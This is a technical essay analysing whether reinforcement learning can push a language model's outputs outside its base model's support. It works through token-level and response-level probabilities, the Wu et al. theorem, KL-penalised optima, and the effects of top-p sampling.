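# Can Reinforcement Learning Leave the Base Model's Support? The Claim for Single Tokens and for Whole Responses

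## What support means for a token and for a whole response

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It first learns to predict tokens from a very large body of text. Many developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a set of problems, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. After this training, models solve many more mathematics and programming problems on the first attempt. Some researchers nevertheless hold that the training can only raise the probability of text the base model could already write. Here, "base model" means the model before reinforcement learning, whatever training it had earlier.

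In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a range of trained models and concluded that their reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the opposite conclusion in its title. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) cite work by Liu and colleagues, who argue that reinforcement learning can substantially expand reasoning in domains where the base model had less training.

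Theorists often state the claim in terms of support, the set of outcomes to which a distribution assigns probability above zero. On this view, a trained model cannot produce anything outside its base model's support. This wording doesn't specify whether an outcome is a single token, a whole response or a final answer, or whether "above zero" is meant literally or means "above some probability large enough to matter".

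### From scores to responses

At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z(v) is the score of token v, then

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over all V tokens u in the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 5, 2 and −10. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 0.000045, so their probabilities are about 0.953, 0.047 and 0.0000003. The last token is very unlikely, but its probability is not zero, and no finite score could make it zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. *r-softmax* (2023) treats this as a defect for some uses and proposes a replacement function that can return exact zeros. Language models ordinarily keep the standard softmax for choosing tokens.

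Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the Sampled Token* that modern language models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. They found that only a few tokens at each position have a non-negligible probability. The rest have tiny but positive probabilities.

The probability of a token depends on its prefix, meaning the prompt and all the tokens written so far. A response of T tokens therefore has a probability given by the product rule:

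π(response) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(T),

where p(t) is the probability of the t-th token given its prefix. Here π stands for the trained model; the same rule holds for the base model, q. Multiplication makes long responses improbable very fast. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, use a uniform model as their point of comparison, one that picks every token blindly. Such a model gives each token probability 1/V, but it gives a particular response of T tokens only V⁻ᵀ. With 100,000 tokens and a response of length ten, that is 10⁻⁵⁰.

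The sampling method can set a token's probability at a given position to exactly zero. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both evaluated their models at temperature 0.6 with a "top-p" value of 0.95. This temperature sharpens the distribution by dividing the scores by 0.6 before the softmax. Top-p sampling then keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.95 and discards the rest. In the example with three tokens, the first token reaches 0.95 by itself, so the sampler would never write the second, although the softmax gave it nearly 5%. Wu and colleagues therefore limit their statement about positive probabilities to an unmasked softmax with finite scores.

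### What the training changes

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses some form of policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the rule by which an agent acts, here the model itself). The model samples a response to a prompt, and a grader returns a reward R. The procedure subtracts a baseline b, roughly the score one would expect on that prompt, and moves the parameters in the direction

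(R − b) × ∇ log π(response).

The update makes a response more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the update splits into a separate term for each token in the response, all multiplied by the same factor R − b. A lucky last step therefore gets the same factor as the nine sound steps before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it remains hard to know which tokens deserved the credit or the blame.

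Peng and colleagues write out how the update pushes token scores at a single position. For a response that did well, the score of the sampled token moves up in proportion to one minus its probability, and the score of every other token moves down in proportion to that token's own probability. A sampled token that had probability 0.1 thus gets a push of 0.9. But the update changes the model's parameters, which also set the probabilities of other tokens after other prefixes, so its effects spread beyond that position.

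All of this requires that the model has already written a good response. A common variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Yue and colleagues sampled eight per prompt in their training runs. If all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average, so R − b is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update apart from any penalty terms. The theorem that a response of probability zero can never be learned is based on the same dependence on samples.

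How much the model can learn from a failed response depends on when the reward arrives. An outcome reward is one score for the finished response, typically 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a score after each token or step. In the formal setting of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, each prompt has exactly one correct response. The outcome reward is 1 only if the model reproduces all of it, while the process reward is 1 after each token as long as the response is correct so far. A response that first goes wrong at its last token therefore receives no outcome reward but still receives process reward for every earlier token.

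To find out what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it does at the first attempt, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p and the samples are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Drawing exactly k samples and checking whether any passed gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Yue and colleagues therefore used an established method. They drew n samples, with n at least k, counted the correct ones, and computed the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one correct sample. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct sample, so the estimate is 0.5.

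### Strict support and threshold support

A model's strict support is the set of all outputs with probability above zero. Its threshold support is the set of all outputs with probability above a chosen cutoff ε. Some papers use "empirical support" to mean threshold support or a measured proxy for it. Claims about either kind of support can be made at three levels. A token-level claim is about the probability of each next token given its prefix. A sequence-level claim is about the probability of a whole response. An answer-level claim is about the total probability of all responses that end in the same answer.

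For strict support, the token and response levels coincide. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a finite response has positive probability exactly when all its tokens do. The strict claim for finite responses is therefore equivalent to the strict claim for tokens, and a counterexample to either refutes both. An answer has positive probability if at least one response leading to it does.

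With an ordinary softmax, the strict claim also rules nothing out. Every token has positive probability after every prefix, so the base model's strict support contains every finite response that the generation rules permit, including gibberish and undiscovered proofs. The trained model also uses a softmax, so its strict support is the same set. Reinforcement learning cannot leave this set, but only because no permitted response lies outside it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomically large k, even uniform sampling over the token dictionary would find the correct reasoning. Their claim therefore has to rest on realistic values of k, for which they name 128 and 1,024, and choosing such a value amounts to choosing a threshold.

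With a threshold, a response can be outside the base model's support even when each of its tokens is inside it. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and treat each step as one token. At every step the base model picks the right token with probability 0.1, provided the earlier steps were right. The chance of a correct response is then 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If training raises each of the ten probabilities to 0.99, that chance becomes 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90. In the table, a cutoff of ε = 0.01 applies to both models, and only one response is assumed to lead to the correct answer.

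| Level | Base model | Trained model | Outside the base model's threshold support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token (each correct step) | 0.1 | 0.99 | No |
| Sequence (the correct response) | 0.0000000001 | about 0.90 | Yes |
| Answer (all responses that reach it) | 0.0000000001 | about 0.90 | Yes |

No token in this example was rare, even before training. A probability of 0.1 is ten thousand times what uniform random choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 would give. Yet the chance of seeing the whole response even once in 8,192 samples from the base model is less than one in a million. After training, it appears nine times out of ten. Most of this increase comes when the per-step probabilities are already high. The whole response has a probability of only about 0.001 when every step is at 0.5, and about 0.35 when every step is at 0.9. Wu and colleagues use the term "empirical support diffusion"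 for a response rising from negligible to observable probability while the strict support stays the same. Whether training can bring about this change depends on the reward and on what else the model is trained on. With an outcome reward on this problem alone, the base model would almost never produce a success to learn from. A process reward could reinforce a correct first step, which the model would produce in about one in ten attempts.

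If a response has a probability above ε, every token in it is also above the same cutoff ε, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. The converse does not hold. When every token in a response of T tokens is above ε, the response is only guaranteed a probability above εᵀ, which is 10⁻²⁰ for ε = 0.01 and ten tokens. An answer can be much more likely than any single response that gives it, because many rare responses can share an answer. A million different correct solutions, each with probability 10⁻⁸, together give their answer a probability of 0.01. The model would then reach the answer about once in a hundred attempts and would hardly ever repeat a solution.

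### Where researchers set the cutoff

There is no standard threshold, and both the type of threshold and its value vary. For tokens, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) checks whether the base model gave a token a probability below 0.01, among other cutoffs. Peng and colleagues use rank instead, checking whether the model keeps a non-negligible probability on its N most likely candidates.

A fixed cutoff works badly for whole responses of realistic length. A response of 1,000 tokens in which every token has probability 0.99 has a total probability of about one in 23,000, and Yue and colleagues allowed their models up to 16,384 tokens. Any cutoff that sampling could test would exclude most of what a model ordinarily writes, because it is long. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu avoid this by making the cutoff depend on length. They count a prompt as on the base model's support if the probability of its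 correct response shrinks no faster than polynomially in the response length T, and as off the support if the base model does not do significantly better than uniform guessing.

Experiments mostly judge support by answers. Wu and colleagues add up the probability of all correct responses to a question and call the question accessible if the total exceeds ε. They cannot observe this total directly, so they draw n samples and record whether any passed. The number of samples then acts as an approximate cutoff, since a question with a success probability of exactly 1/n produces at least one correct response in about 63% of such trials. When no sample passes, the result gives only an upper bound on the success probability. Zero successes in 8,192 samples implies, with 95% confidence, a probability below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. Base models with success probabilities as different as one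 in 10,000 and one in ten billion are both compatible with that result.

Yue and colleagues' informal argument for their claim also depends on whether it concerns single tokens or whole responses. They reason that the space of possible responses is so large that training can find rewarded responses only among those the base model already tends to produce. In their view, a sample unlike the base model's usual responses will most likely be nonsense and score badly, so the trained model ends up producing responses the base model already favoured. Under the strict definition of support, this argument fails, because any response sampled from the model at the start of training is in the base model's support. It is more plausible as a claim about whole responses whose probability under the base model falls below some practical threshold. Even then, it does not account for the ten-step case, where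 a model could become reliable at each step by practising on other, shorter problems and then produce a chain that would not have appeared in any feasible number of samples from the base model.

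## The theorem that a response of probability zero can never be learned

Wu and colleagues turn the dependence on samples into a theorem. They study training with an outcome reward of 1 or 0. For a fixed prompt, let supp(q) be the set of correct responses to which the base model gives a probability above zero, and supp(π) the corresponding set for the trained model. Theorem C.1, in the February 2026 version of their paper, is then

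supp(π) ⊆ supp(q).

If the base model gives a correct response probability zero, so does the trained model, however long training lasts. The theorem covers on-policy training, in which each update uses only responses just sampled from the current model. It concerns whole responses whose probability is exactly zero.

### The induction

The proof is by induction on the number of updates. Let πₙ be the model after n updates.

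1. Before training, π₀ is the base model, so the two sets are equal.
2. Suppose that after n updates the inclusion still holds. Take a correct response y* with q(y*) = 0. Then πₙ(y*) = 0 as well.
3. The next batch of responses comes from πₙ, so y* is not in it. The grader never scores y*. The update has a term for each sampled response and none for y*.
4. Without such a term, the update leaves y* at zero, so πₙ₊₁(y*) = 0. The inclusion holds after n + 1 updates, and therefore after any number.

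A better reward, even a process reward, would not change this, because the model never writes the token in y* to which it assigns probability zero. Adding solutions written by a person or a stronger model would break the argument, since the batch could then contain y*. Wu and colleagues name such outside data and explicit exploration as ways past the limit.

If y* has no term in the update, its probability stays at zero in some models but not in others, depending on how the model stores its probabilities.

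### The corollary on unlimited samples

Corollary C.2 applies the theorem to pass@k as k grows without bound. Let p be the total probability of all correct responses to a prompt. Pass@k tends to 1 if p is above zero, however small, and is 0 at every k if p is zero. By the theorem, if p is zero for the base model, it is also zero for the trained model, so the trained model's limit is never higher than the base model's.

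This is a weak statement about ability. In the ten-step example, where the two models succeed with probabilities 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.90, both limits are 1. But the base model would need about 30 billion samples for a 95% chance of at least one success, while the trained model has a 99% chance with two samples.

Wu and colleagues present the corollary as a ceiling on the trained model, next to the observation that base models often overtake trained ones at large k. The corollary cannot explain that observation, because it places no restriction on any finite k. Elsewhere in the appendix, they write that the trained model's limit is strictly lower under typical conditions. For a single prompt, that would require a limit of 0 for the trained model and 1 for the base model, so training would have to reduce the probability of every correct response to exactly zero. A softmax with finite scores gives every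 response a positive probability, so the limit stays at 1 even if training makes a correct solution so rare that nobody will ever see it.

### Why the theorem excludes nothing for a softmax model

The theorem has consequences only where q(y*) = 0, and an ordinary softmax never gives a permitted response zero probability. The inclusion would still hold if developers replaced the trained weights with random numbers, because a random network with a softmax output also gives every response some probability. Since the inclusion holds for any change to the weights, it cannot show a limit specific to reinforcement learning.

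Wu and colleagues concede that exact zeros and strictly on-policy training are conditions that "rarely hold in practice", and they then turn to a version of the theorem with a minimum probability.

Rounding can turn a token's probability into zero even when its exact value is positive. Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token's probability rounds to zero if its score is more than about 103 below the highest. This zero disappears once the gap narrows enough, so it is not the kind of barrier the theorem requires.

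### From "never sampled" to "stays at zero"

Suppose that a model did give some token a true zero. Whether the zero survives an update depends on what the parameters are.

In a softmax model, the parameters set a score for each token, and an update changes each score by a finite amount. Each token's new probability is its old probability times the exponential of its score change, divided by a common total. Zero times any finite number is zero, so a token with probability zero stays at zero.

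The same holds on average over many samples. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the gradient of the expected reward with respect to an action's score is proportional to the action's probability multiplied by how much better the action is than the current average. The gradient is therefore zero for an action of probability zero, even if that action is the best available.

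The parameters can instead be the probabilities themselves. A gradient step can then produce numbers that don't add up to one, so the procedure replaces them with the nearest valid set of probabilities, which is called projection. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this projected policy gradient as perhaps the most straightforward method of its type.

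Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It samples the first, the response fails, and the update lowers that token's probability to 0.3. The total is now 0.8. Spreading the missing 0.2 equally adds about 0.067 to each token and gives the nearest valid distribution, about 0.37, 0.57 and 0.07. The third token's probability has risen from zero although the model never sampled it. The model will now sample it about once in fifteen attempts, and if it is the right token, ordinary training can reinforce it.

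This result requires both a penalty and the additive correction:

| Change to the first token | Before correction | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower by 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0 | Projection | about 0.37, 0.57, 0.07 |
| Lower by 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0 | Division by the total | 0.375, 0.625, 0 |
| Raise by 0.2 | 0.7, 0.5, 0 | Projection | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |

If the reward is 0 or 1 and the procedure subtracts no baseline, failures cause no update and successes only raise the sampled token's probability, so the third token's probability stays at zero even with projection. Subtracting a baseline, as GRPO does, turns failures into penalties.

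The theorem, as stated for on-policy gradient updates in general, therefore lacks a condition. It must assume that updates multiply old probabilities, as with a softmax, or otherwise guarantee that zeros persist. The counterexample exposes this gap in the proof but does not describe practice, since nobody trains a large language model with a separate table of probabilities for every prefix. Still, neither parameterization provides both zeros and a guarantee that they persist, because a softmax over finite scores never produces a zero, and a zero can become positive when the probabilities themselves are the parameters.

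Another difficulty is parameter sharing: a model uses the same weights for many tokens and prefixes, so a response can change in probability without having a term of its own in the update. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses agents for which some actions are invalid in some situations. Updates against invalid actions in situations the agent visits spread through shared features and suppress valid actions in situations it has not visited. The paper analyses decreases in probability, but the same mechanism can also cause increases. If a language model used an output function that can assign exact zeros, such as r-softmax, training on other prompts could raise a token's score enough to make its probability positive.

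### Masks that never change

Probabilities of exactly zero do occur when a developer masks tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) gives an example in which three actions each have a score of 1 and a mask forbids the third. The probabilities become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed that masking also sets the gradient for the forbidden action's score to zero, and that the update is still a valid policy gradient.

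Suppose that a developer applies the same mask to the model before, during and after training. The mask may forbid different tokens after different prefixes, for instance by allowing only digits in a form's number field, as long as it does not depend on the model's weights. A forbidden token, and every response that contains one, then has probability zero both before and after training. The strict claim is therefore true of tokens and of whole responses, and it rules out learning some of each.

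However, the limit comes from the mask rather than the training method, so training on correct solutions written by people could not get past it either. If the developer removes the mask, the forbidden tokens return with whatever probability the softmax gives them. A model with a fixed mask can also still chain steps it already knows. If the mask permits every token of a chain after its prefix, the whole chain keeps a positive probability, whatever its length.

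### Top-p sampling moves its zeros

Top-p sampling also produces exact zeros, as does top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens. In both cases, which tokens are excluded depends on the model's current probabilities. Both Wu and colleagues and Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling in their tests, so the distributions they sampled from contained exact zeros.

Suppose that three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 after some prefix. The first two add up to 0.96, which passes the cutoff of 0.95, so the sampler never picks the third. Training then penalises the first token until its weight is a third of what it was. The weights are now 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, and dividing by their total of 0.40 gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The first two tokens now add up to only 0.90, so the sampler has to include the third. The third token now appears one time in ten, although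 no training sample contained it at that position.

A response that uses this token after this prefix, and whose other tokens can all be sampled, has gone from zero to positive probability. The strict claim is therefore false for the distributions that top-p sampling produces, both for tokens and for whole responses.

A zero of this kind is also poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. At any one prefix, the tokens that top-p 0.95 discards have at most 5% of the probability between them, but a long response has many chances to include one. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) measured the share of probability that the sampler kept in one setting with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, and it averaged 0.99 per token. If the share were exactly 0.99 at every position, almost every 1,000-token response sampled from the full softmax would contain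 a discarded token and so have probability zero under the truncated sampler.

Truncated sampling can even push unsampled tokens upward systematically. Let μ be the truncated distribution that produces the samples and π the full softmax that the training code updates. Wang and colleagues consider a constant amount c added to the factor R − b of every sampled token. With step size η, it changes the scores on average by

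ηc(μ − π).

When μ and π are the same, the change is zero. In the example with 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, μ is 0.9375, 0.0625 and 0, so μ − π is 0.0375, 0.0025 and −0.04. If c is negative, these signs flip, and only the third token's score rises. This happens because penalising one token always raises the scores of the others a little. With full sampling, each token's own penalties cancel these increases on average, but a token that is never sampled receives no penalties to cancel them.

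With GRPO, c can be negative even though the factors of the responses to each prompt average to zero. Long responses contain more tokens and fail more often, so the average over tokens can be negative. In runs with a two-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues measured an average of about −0.08 when they counted responses that hit the length limit as failures.

They solve a simplified case exactly, with top-k sampling, k equally likely tokens at the top and all other tokens equally unlikely. If x is the total probability of the discarded tokens, then under a constant c

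dx/dt = −ηcκx²(1 − x), where κ = 1/k + 1/(V − k).

For negative c, x grows slowly while it is small, then faster, and reaches one half in finite time. Reaching one half takes about five times as long from 1% as from 5%. For positive c, x shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

In the runs that counted overlong responses as failures, the spread of the model's token probabilities rose sharply within 17 updates. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 updates and to zero after 50. The model had clearly moved outside the set of tokens it previously sampled, but the reward did not select the new ones, since the grader had never scored them. Leaving a sampler's support is therefore not in itself a sign of learning.

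### Training systems that reuse the mask

Developers can remove this drift by applying the sampler's mask again when they compute the update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, calls this "Keep Sampling Mask". DeepSeek uses top-p and top-k sampling in training to keep extremely unlikely tokens from becoming targets of the update. But truncation alone destabilises training, because the model that produced the samples and the model being trained then have different sets of possible tokens. DeepSeek therefore stores each mask at sampling time and applies it to the model being trained. The developers found that combining truncated sampling with the stored masks preserved language consistency.

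*Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the rule as a formula and names MAI-Thinking-1 as a Microsoft model that uses it. Tokens in the sampler's set keep their scores, all others get minus infinity, and the softmax is applied to the result. Wang and colleagues' runs with an equivalent correction reached 69.2% on the held-out problems after 100 updates.

The theorem can still fail over a whole training run when the mask is reused. DeepSeek takes the mask from the model that sampled the current batch, not from the base model, so the mask can change with the next batch. In the example with 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the masked update includes only the first two tokens. A penalty on the first lowers its score and raises the second's by the same amount, without directly changing the third's. Once the two scores have each moved by 0.3, the full probabilities are about 0.846, 0.103 and 0.051. The first two now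 add up to just under 0.95, so the next round of sampling includes the third.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an earlier method, NLPO, which takes its top-p mask from a copy of the model and refreshes the copy at a fixed interval. A longer interval keeps the same tokens at probability zero for longer. If the copy always remained the base model, and the developers also kept its mask at test time, the trained model could never write a token outside the base model's top-p set at any prefix. Neither method keeps the mask fixed in this way, because NLPO refreshes the copy and DeepSeek computes a new mask for each batch.

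Wang and colleagues surveyed 19 training programs, three systems for generating text, and 123 technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed how they sampled during training, seven used a sampler that differed from the model under training and did not correct for the difference. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* avoid the problem by switching truncation off, with temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0. The sampler can then produce any token in the vocabulary, so there are no zero probabilities for training to preserve.

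## What a penalty for leaving the base model allows

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward to keep training from carrying the model far from its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖q) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model π writes more responses that are unlikely under the base model q. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Training then aims to maximise

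J(π) = E[R(y)] − (1/β) KL(π‖q),

where E[R(y)] is the trained model's average reward. The coefficient 1/β is the amount of reward that one nat of divergence costs. Many papers write β for the coefficient itself, so their large β is a small β here.

The training objective with this penalty has an exact solution, so we can work out what the penalty forbids and whether it stops training from leaving the base model's support.

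### The best model under the penalty

Consider the distribution

π*(y) = q(y) exp(βR(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ q(y) exp(βR(y)).

It multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Putting π* into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

J(π) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(βR) as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory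 by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

The exponential of a finite reward is positive, so π* has the same strict support as q. If q is a softmax model, that support includes every possible output.

With a reward of 0 or 1, let p be the base model's total probability of a correct response. Every correct response then gets the same factor, e^β/Z, and the optimum succeeds with probability

p e^β / (1 − p + p e^β).

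The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of success by e^β and leaves the ratio of probabilities between any two correct responses unchanged. As the coefficient 1/β goes to zero, the probability of an incorrect response goes to zero and that of each correct response y approaches q(y)/p. This limit is the base model conditioned on success, and its divergence from q is −log p. One could sample from it without training by drawing from the base model until the grader accepts a response.

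Wu and colleagues use this limit to describe training recipes that drop the penalty. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains that a penalty that approaches zero differs from no penalty. With no penalty, every distribution over correct responses earns the maximum reward of 1, including one that puts all its probability on a single solution. The objective has no unique optimum, so the result depends on the path training takes.

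### The same optimum, token by token

A model has to produce π* through its next-token probabilities. Let h(s) be the average of exp(βR) over the base model's completions of a prefix s. Adding up π* over all responses that begin with s gives q(s)h(s)/Z. Dividing this quantity for s followed by a token v by the same quantity for s alone gives

π*(v | s) = q(v | s) × h(s, v) / h(s).

Each token's probability is multiplied by the ratio of expected exp(βR) after the token to expected exp(βR) before it. The product of these ratios over a whole response simplifies to exp(βR)/Z, the factor for the response. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the equivalent result for sequential decisions in general.

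For the base model conditioned on success, the ratio of a token's new probability to its base probability is the chance of success after the token divided by the chance before it. In the ten-step problem, where each correct token has a base probability of 0.1, the chance of finishing correctly after t correct steps is 0.1 to the power 10 − t. Each further correct token raises that chance tenfold, so conditioning raises the token's probability from 0.1 to 1. The probability of the full correct response rises by a factor of ten billion. The KL divergence from the base model is 10 × ln 10, about 23 nats, or 2.3 nats per token.

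### What the coefficient rules out

Dymetman inverts the formula for the success rate to find the β that a given target requires. To succeed with probability μ, the optimum needs

β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p)/p).

For the optimum to have a 90% success rate when the base model's is one in ten billion, the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient must be 2.2 + 23.0, or about 25.2, so the coefficient is about 0.04. The optimum then lies 20.4 nats from the base model, and the penalty is 0.81. Subtracting that from the average reward of 0.90 leaves 0.09, which is still far more than the base model's average reward.

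The table applies the formula to other coefficients. Its last column gives the base success rate at which the optimum succeeds half the time, which acts as an answer-level threshold.

| Coefficient 1/β | Optimum's success rate on the ten-step problem | Base success rate needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.000000003 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.000002 | 0.00005 |
| 0.04 | 0.88 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.01 | almost 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
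| 0.001 | almost 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |

In practice, a coefficient of 0.1 rules out the ten-step solution. At 0.01 or below, the penalty allows solutions far too rare to detect by any sampling from the base model.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters, and compared them with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. At 0.3, the penalised model solved 82.5% of problems within eight samples on a task called PantryPlan, slightly more than the 79.7% for rehearsal. On another task, MathIR, it solved only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for rehearsal. Wu and colleagues cite several recipes that use no penalty, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

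ProRL, the main recipe that Wu and colleagues test, includes a penalty but periodically replaces the base model in it with a more recent copy of the trained model. If each round reached its optimum, each replacement would add another factor of exp(βR). With a coefficient of 0.1, the success rate on the ten-step problem would be about two in a million after one round, 4.6% after two and 99.9% after three. A penalty with these replacements therefore sets no lasting limit, even at a coefficient that would keep the success rate near zero if the base model stayed in place.

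All these figures describe the optimum, which training may never reach. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that GRPO and similar methods only approximate this objective. The larger obstacle is finding a first success by sampling, which almost never happens on the ten-step problem. Until a sampled response succeeds, the reward contributes nothing to the update, and neither does the penalty, because the trained model starts out identical to the base model. The model therefore doesn't change, even though one with a 90% success rate would score higher after the penalty.

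### Why trained models still lose solutions

With a reward of 0 or 1, the factor e^β/Z is never below 1, so π* makes every correct response at least as likely as the base model does. Its pass@k is therefore at least as high as the base model's on every prompt and at every k. For a fixed prompt, Wu and colleagues' own formula contradicts their statement that the reweighting can lower the total probability of correct responses. When a base model overtakes its trained version at large k, the cause must be a difference between the trained model and π*.

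Dymetman examines one such difference in an example small enough to compute exactly. A model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the grader accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The trained model chooses its last token by looking only at the middle one, so it cannot represent the base model conditioned on success. At β = 5, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 10, where the penalty is weaker, it put 97% on just one of those three. The conditioned base model, which the formula gives as the limit, would have put about 49% on the six correct sequences whose middle token differs from the other two. Weakening the penalty therefore moved the trained model away from that limit.

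Large language models are far more flexible than this, but they face a similar difficulty. To match π*, a model must adjust each token according to h, which depends on everything it might write afterwards. It is much easier to always write one memorised solution. The penalty does little to prevent this because, as *ARMOR* (2026) points out, it penalises the model for writing responses that are unlikely under the base model, but not for ceasing to write valid ones.

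Such a collapse can add little to the penalty. In the earlier case of a million correct solutions, each with probability 10⁻⁸ under the base model, conditioning on success gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, while always writing the same solution gives 18.4. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the difference lowers the reward by 0.014. A model that always writes one correct solution therefore scores higher than one that keeps all million in their original proportions but fails 2% of the time.

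*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model directly towards the base model conditioned on success, using a family of divergences that can also penalise missing solutions. On a formal theorem-proving benchmark, this method covered more problems than any earlier method in the comparison.

### Entropy can rise

Wu and colleagues also derive a general loss of diversity from the formula for π*. According to their Theorem C.6, any update of this kind lowers the entropy of the response distribution unless the reward is constant. Entropy is the average of −log p(y) over responses y drawn from the distribution p, and it is higher when the probability is more spread out.

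A prompt with three possible responses refutes the theorem. Suppose the base model assigns probability 0.9 to a wrong response and 0.05 to each of two correct ones, for an entropy of 0.39 nats. Conditioning on success changes these probabilities to 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which raises the entropy to 0.69 nats. The counterexample also works without taking the penalty to zero. With a penalty coefficient of about 0.46, the optimal probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.04 nats.

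The error is in a step that sets the trained model's entropy equal to the base model's entropy minus KL(π‖q). In the example, this would give 0.39 − 2.30 = −1.91 nats, and an entropy cannot be negative. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the correct identity,

H(π) = −KL(π‖q) − Σ π(y) log q(y).

The last sum weights log q(y) by the trained model's probabilities, but the faulty step effectively weights it by the base model's. The results differ whenever training favours responses that were rare under the base model. In the example, both correct responses had a base probability of 0.05, so the identity gives −2.30 + 3.00 = 0.69 nats.

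Entropy does fall in many other cases, such as when the base model spreads its errors over many wrong responses and only a few are correct. Wu and colleagues' measurements on mathematics problems fit this for final answers, whose entropy was lower in all five trained models than in their base models. For DAPO-32B, for example, it fell from 1.61 to 0.61 nats. However, the average entropy per token rose in two of the five, including DAPO-32B, where it went from 0.18 to 0.29 nats.

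The theorem is about whole responses, so it concerns neither quantity. A response's entropy is the expected sum of its token entropies, so multiplying the average token entropy by the average length gives a rough estimate of it. For DAPO-32B, whose responses grew from about 1,400 to 5,000 tokens, the estimate rises from about 260 to 1,450 nats. The trained model apparently wrote more varied responses that led to fewer distinct answers.

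### Sharpening responses and sharpening tokens

Some researchers describe reinforcement learning as "sharpening", meaning that it makes already likely responses likelier still. One can test this idea by sharpening a base model directly, without any reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, do so by raising each response's probability to a power α above 1 and rescaling:

π(y) ∝ q(y)^α.

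*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that this is the penalised optimum when the reward is the base model's own log-probability of the response. In the notation used here, α = 1 + β.

Sampling at a low temperature applies the same power to each token's probability separately, and the two procedures can favour different responses. Suppose a response can open with token a, which has probability 0.4 and only one possible continuation, or with token b, which has probability 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. The four responses have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With α = 2:

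| What is squared | Weight of a | Weight of b | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | 0.4² = 0.16 | 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Each token | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.31 |

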